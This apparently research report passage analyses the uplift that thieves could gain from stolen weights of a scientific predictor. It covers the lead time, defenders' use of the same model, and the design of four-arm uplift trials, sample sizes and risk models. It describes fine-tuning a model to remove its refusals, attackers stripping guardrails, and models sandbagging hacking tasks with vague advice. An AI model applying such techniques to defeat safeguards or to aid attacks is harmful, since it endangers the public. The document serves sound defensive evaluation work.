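A state service that stayed inside the developer's network could renew its advantage by copying each new version. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. If a new version came out every three months, each six months ahead of open agents on release, and the service took two months to set it up, the service would have a four-month advantage each time it started using a new version. That advantage would shrink to one month by the time the next version was ready to use.

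The harm can outlast the four-month window. Nobody can recall stolen data or a virus that is already spreading. A thief could also save the predictor's answers, and any working design among them would remain usable after open agents had caught up. How much harm a group could do in four months depends on the attack. If an intrusion takes hours, the group could attempt many. It could finish only part of a weapons project that takes years, but a few weeks with the predictor at the start might be enough to choose the right design from many candidates.

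### Would a predictor's lead shrink as fast as other models' leads?

The six-month figure is close to the lags researchers have measured, which are about four months for general ability and four to seven months for cyber skills. Those lags are between open and closed developers who use similar methods and data, and the open developers can learn from closed models' outputs. The lags are a reasonable guide if the predictor is ahead mainly because its developer used more computing power.

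A lead that came from a different training method could be shorter or much longer. LawZero has published the main ideas behind its design, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a few lines of code can reveal an important technique. They also report that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer with a quarter of the computing power used to train the predictor could match it after about 16 months. But developers of open models compete mostly on coding and agent tasks. If none of them tried to build a scientific predictor, general progress might take years to close the gap.

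Data could give the most lasting lead. Suppose the predictor learned partly from ten laboratories' unpublished records of failed experiments over five years. To match it, another developer would have to obtain the records, repeat much of the work, or train a model on answers collected through the predictor's interface. A group that stole the weights could have an advantage for years on questions the records cover, and two months of preparation would hardly reduce it.

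The predictor's advantages would probably disappear at different times. Better calibration might go first, because developers of open models can already train for it. Better resolution on untested laboratory questions could last longest if it came from private data.

### What could defenders do with the same predictor?

The developer's copy of the predictor gives the same answers as the stolen one, so a defender could use it to find the plans the stolen copy would rate highest and block those first. The thief's plans might still differ from these if the thief retrained the model or used it to judge proposals from a different agent.

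Defenders can also start before any theft, which matters because they might never learn of one. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave models with strong cyber skills to small groups of organisations first. Anthropic and OpenAI did so to let defenders prepare. If the predictor's developer did the same, software makers could fix many of the flaws before a thief used a stolen copy to find them.

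This would offset the thief's gain most fully for an online service that one company can fix for everyone at once. For software on people's own computers, the benefit depends on who installs the fix. If 80% of owners do, an uplift of 7 points against a randomly chosen computer falls to 1.4. A criminal who will accept any victim can search for the other 20%, so fixes do more to protect a particular well-maintained target than to reduce crime overall.

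Defenders have fewer quick remedies against a new pathogen. The predictor might help researchers choose a promising vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, which would probably take longer than four months. The predictor could help sooner with screening orders for dangerous materials, if suppliers could act on its estimates immediately. The defender's copy would therefore offset much less of the thief's gain than it would with a software flaw.

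Defenders would also have to get past the guardrail, which the thief can leave out. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face turned to open-weight models while investigating the July attack, because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly blocked its requests as an attempted attack. Scientist AI's guardrail could cause the same problem, because explaining how to exploit a flaw might raise the estimated chance of harm no matter who asked. The developer could give vetted defenders a less restricted interface, but every organisation with that access would also need to be secured, since the unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview got in through a contractor's account.

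## How could the uplift be measured?

The closest precedent is OpenAI's August 2025 study of how dangerous attackers could make its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues adapted the model as a capable attacker might, then compared it with models that people could already use. A test of a stolen predictor would need both steps and would also have to measure what the predictor and an open agent can do together.

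### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They further trained gpt-oss not to refuse requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in either biology or cyber, giving it a web browser and, for cyber, a command line.

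In biology, they compared it with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Adapted gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
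| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3 on practical knowledge, rather than one point above it. Some of OpenAI's margins of error were several points wide, so either difference is effectively a tie.

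In their cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the tests do not show what gpt-oss added beyond other open models. Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on professional-level exercises slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints.

They also tried a set-up close to a paired system, in which gpt-oss proposed several actions at each step and then picked the best one itself. This helped only a little, and none of the extra methods they tried in cyber added more than four points. The result suggests that an agent gains little from judging its own proposals, but a separate, more accurate judge might do better.

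OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capabilities already available but did not significantly advance them. This contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the other open models or give them the same tools. For example, if the adapted gpt-oss scores 50% on a test and an unadapted rival scores 46%, gpt-oss seems to add 4 points. But if the same adaptation would raise the rival to 52%, an attacker could already do better without gpt-oss. The study therefore probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution when deciding whether to release a model. It also understated what attackers could already do with the rivals.

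This bias could raise or lower the measured uplift from a stolen predictor. Evaluators who adapted the predictor thoroughly but used an open agent as downloaded would overstate the uplift. Evaluators with long experience of open agents and only a week with the predictor could understate it, and the developer might then protect the weights too little.

### Tests of later open models

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported testing it under hostile adaptation before release. Developers more often compare a new model with existing ones as released.

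Meta compared Code World Model, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters, with three other open models on 40 professional hacking exercises. Code World Model solved 10, and the others solved 7, 10 and 11. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk. *CWM* (2025), the model's technical paper, summarises the assessment, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the details. With only 40 exercises, the 95% margin of error for a score of 25% is about 13 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

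Meta left out tests of hostile adaptation because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, though it said it planned to include them in future. The assumption is weak for an open model. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could not have removed them themselves.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, it scored 37.0% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 43.5% for Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 and 48.0% for Kimi K3. Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cyber risk from the rating of Muse Spark, a generally stronger model, rather than measuring it directly. That inference would be unreliable for a scientific predictor, which could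 be poor at hacking by itself and still improve another agent's choices.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks that month to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote together treats worst-case tests under hostile adaptation as necessary before an open release.

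### A test with four arms

To measure what a predictor adds, evaluators could give the same tasks to four setups: an open agent alone, an open agent with a person who queries the predictor, a predictor converted into an agent and working alone, and a paired system. Comparing different setups would measure different effects.

| Comparison of success rates | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Best arm with the predictor, minus the open agent alone | Theft uplift |
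| Better of the converted predictor and the paired system, minus the person who questions the predictor | Conversion uplift |
| Converted predictor alone, minus the open agent alone | Whether the predictor could replace an open agent |

An arm with an extra person might do better because of that person's ideas, so every arm should include someone with the same training who works the same number of hours. In the open-agent arm, that person could put questions to a second open model. If that model and the predictor both returned only a probability, participants would not know which one they were using, so their expectations could not affect the result.

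The arms also need equal computing budgets. At the prices used earlier, running a converted predictor on a task might cost $1,000, while running an open agent would cost $15. For $1,000, the open agent could attempt the task more than 60 times, or another open model could check its every step. If the test didn't allow these options, some of the predictor's apparent benefit would come from the extra spending. The budget should include the cost of converting the predictor, which a thief would also have to pay.

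Equal effort is harder to define. Evaluators could give each arm's engineers the same number of weeks, which resembles what a thief with limited time would face. But people have spent years learning to get good results from open agents, while a predictor would be new to everyone. To estimate the worst case, evaluators should keep improving each arm until further work stops helping, and report how long that took.

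Stand-in tasks would let evaluators run the test without helping anyone cause harm. In cybersecurity, agents could attack an isolated network built for the purpose. In biology, they could try to raise the yield of a harmless enzyme or find out why an experiment had failed. The answers should not be online. For OpenAI's troubleshooting test, scientists wrote out unpublished procedures from their own laboratory work, then added an error to each and described what would go wrong. The final test had 52 questions, each about a different procedure.

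Models can respond too cautiously even to harmless tasks. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on a hacking exercise instead of carrying out the steps, which may have lowered its score. Evaluators should check for this, because the baseline will look too low if the agent doesn't fully attempt the tasks.

Some of the tasks should limit attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking set. Someone searching software in private might accept that, but 367 attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. An agent with unlimited tries can succeed through persistence instead of good judgement, so a test that allowed them would miss the situations where a predictor should help most.

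Evaluators could start measuring the uplift before anyone finishes a Scientist AI. Suppose a laboratory has run twenty versions of an experiment and recorded which ones worked. Evaluators could make an artificial predictor by adding random errors to the true results, then let an open agent use it to choose among the twenty. They could vary the size of the errors to find out how accurate a predictor must be to raise the agent's success rate by, say, 5 percentage points. This test would not show whether LawZero can build a predictor that accurate.

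### How many people would the test need?

If each person in a trial either succeeds or fails, the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per arm, or about 1,700 for four arms.

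| Success rates compared | Difference | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 10 points | about 140 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | about 430 |
| 10% and 17% (the theft uplift in the invented example) | 7 points | about 370 |
| 14% and 17% (the conversion uplift in the same example) | 3 points | about 2,300 |

The trial by Hong and colleagues allowed each person up to 156 hours in the laboratory, so 1,700 people could need about 265,000 hours. Detecting a 3-point uplift from converting the predictor into an agent would take more than five times as many people per arm as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. A trial large enough to measure what the theft adds could therefore easily be too small to show whether the conversion mattered.

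A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence of safety. If 5% of people succeed in each of two arms of 100, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the true success rate could have doubled without the trial detecting it. With 430 people per arm, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either way.

Picking the best of the three arms that use the predictor also tends to overstate the uplift, because chance helps determine which arm scores highest. If all three had a true success rate of 10%, the highest measured rate would average about 11.2% with 430 people per arm. Evaluators could avoid this by using a small pilot to find the best use of the predictor, then testing only that use against the open agent with new people. The main trial would need about 860 people to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but it would no longer measure conversion uplift.

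### Cheaper substitutes

Automated tasks avoid most of this cost because agents can attempt them without people. Every arm can also attempt the same tasks, which makes differences easier to detect. Suppose the predictor turned failure into success on 6% of tasks and success into failure on 1%, raising the overall success rate from 5% to 10%. About 220 tasks would then give the same 80% power. The tasks would need to be varied, because running one task 220 times would show only how much the predictor helped with that task.

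If the tasks are too hard, every arm scores zero and the test can't tell them apart, as happened on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Meta had the same problem when all four of its models failed to break into any of ten practice machines. It also counted the intermediate steps, and there the models did differ, completing between 41% and 54% on average. However, whenever a model failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result and let it continue. A real attacker would not have this help, so these scores are a poor guide to the chance of completing a whole attack.

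Automated tests also leave out hands-on laboratory work and most of what defenders do. Meta's exercises, for example, did not reproduce the monitoring and security controls of a company network. Such tests are therefore a better guide to whether a predictor improves an agent's decisions than to how often a group would succeed.

Expert forecasts can cover attacks that nobody could ethically test, and they cost far less than a trial. In a study by Murray and colleagues, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help with one type of attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and their estimates of uplift varied more as the AI's assumed abilities grew. Forecasts about people can also be badly wrong. In the laboratory trial, the number of people who succeeded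 without AI was only about a third of what Hong and colleagues had expected. Experts would have even less information about a scientific predictor, which none of them has used.

A quantitative risk model combines such estimates with other evidence. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

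Suppose a group makes 20 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If a stolen predictor raises the chance of success to 17%, the expected harm rises to $3.4 million. If it also saves enough time for 30 attempts a year, the expected harm rises to $5.1 million. A four-arm test that counted only successes per attempt would miss the effect of the additional attempts.

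To show the uncertainty, analysts give each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws many random combinations from those ranges and calculates the harm for each. The results are only as reliable as the ranges, and nobody has data for a stolen predictor.

The existing cyber risk models also estimate AI's contribution from scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A converted predictor might score badly on both while making a paired system much better, and a risk model that used only the predictor's scores would show little uplift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also allows uplift studies as evidence, so analysts could use the results of a four-arm test instead.

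Murray and colleagues tried using language models to simulate the experts, which would make it cheaper to update the estimates. The simulated experts gave chances of success close to those from the human experts but often predicted much less uplift in quantities, and they predicted a lower total risk. The difference grew as the AI was assumed to manage harder tasks, so simulated experts could understate the danger from a very capable predictor.

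The cheaper methods work best together. Evaluators could use automated tests to find the tasks where the predictor changes results, run a human trial on only those tasks, and then use a risk model to estimate the effect on harm.

### Using the result

A developer should decide before the test what result would change its plans. Otherwise it could see the result first and then choose a limit that the predictor passes. The limit should be in absolute terms, such as no more than 3 percentage points of theft uplift on a named set of tasks, with a separate ceiling on the total success rate. The developer would also have to explain why it chose those figures, because the success rate on harmless tasks is not the probability of a real attack.

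The developer should compare the limit with the upper end of the margin of error. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the measured uplift is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −2 to +4. The measured uplift is below the limit, but the true uplift could be above it. Treating this result as a failure until a larger test narrows the interval would remove the incentive to run a small test and present its uncertain result as reassuring.

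If the theft uplift might exceed the limit, the developer should protect the weights against more capable thieves. If the uplift is clearly small, it could spend less on protecting them. Publishing the weights calls for stronger evidence, because a release allows many more attempts and nobody can reverse it. Stricter security is easier to reverse if it proves unnecessary.

Tse and colleagues sort possible releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone it should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. They recommend setting the boundaries by an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences. To apply the zones to a measured uplift, a developer would still have to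 choose the numbers that separate them.

Every result needs a dated baseline that specifies the exact models, software and budgets in the open-agent arm. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when a developer materially changes a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Evaluators should also retest a stolen predictor when a stronger open agent becomes available, even if the predictor has not changed.

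A stronger open agent can shrink the theft uplift, as in the earlier example, or increase it. Suppose the new agent raises success with open tools from 10% to 15%. If it proposes many more good plans but still struggles to choose between them, the paired system might improve from 17% to 28%, and the uplift would rise from 7 points to 13. The agent's scores without the predictor would not show whether the uplift had risen or fallen.

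Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the baseline for a long laboratory trial might be out of date before the trial ended. The developer could repeat the automated tests after each major open release and run another human trial only if those results changed by more than a preset amount. It would also have to protect the converted predictor it built for the tests, because a thief who stole it could skip the conversion.
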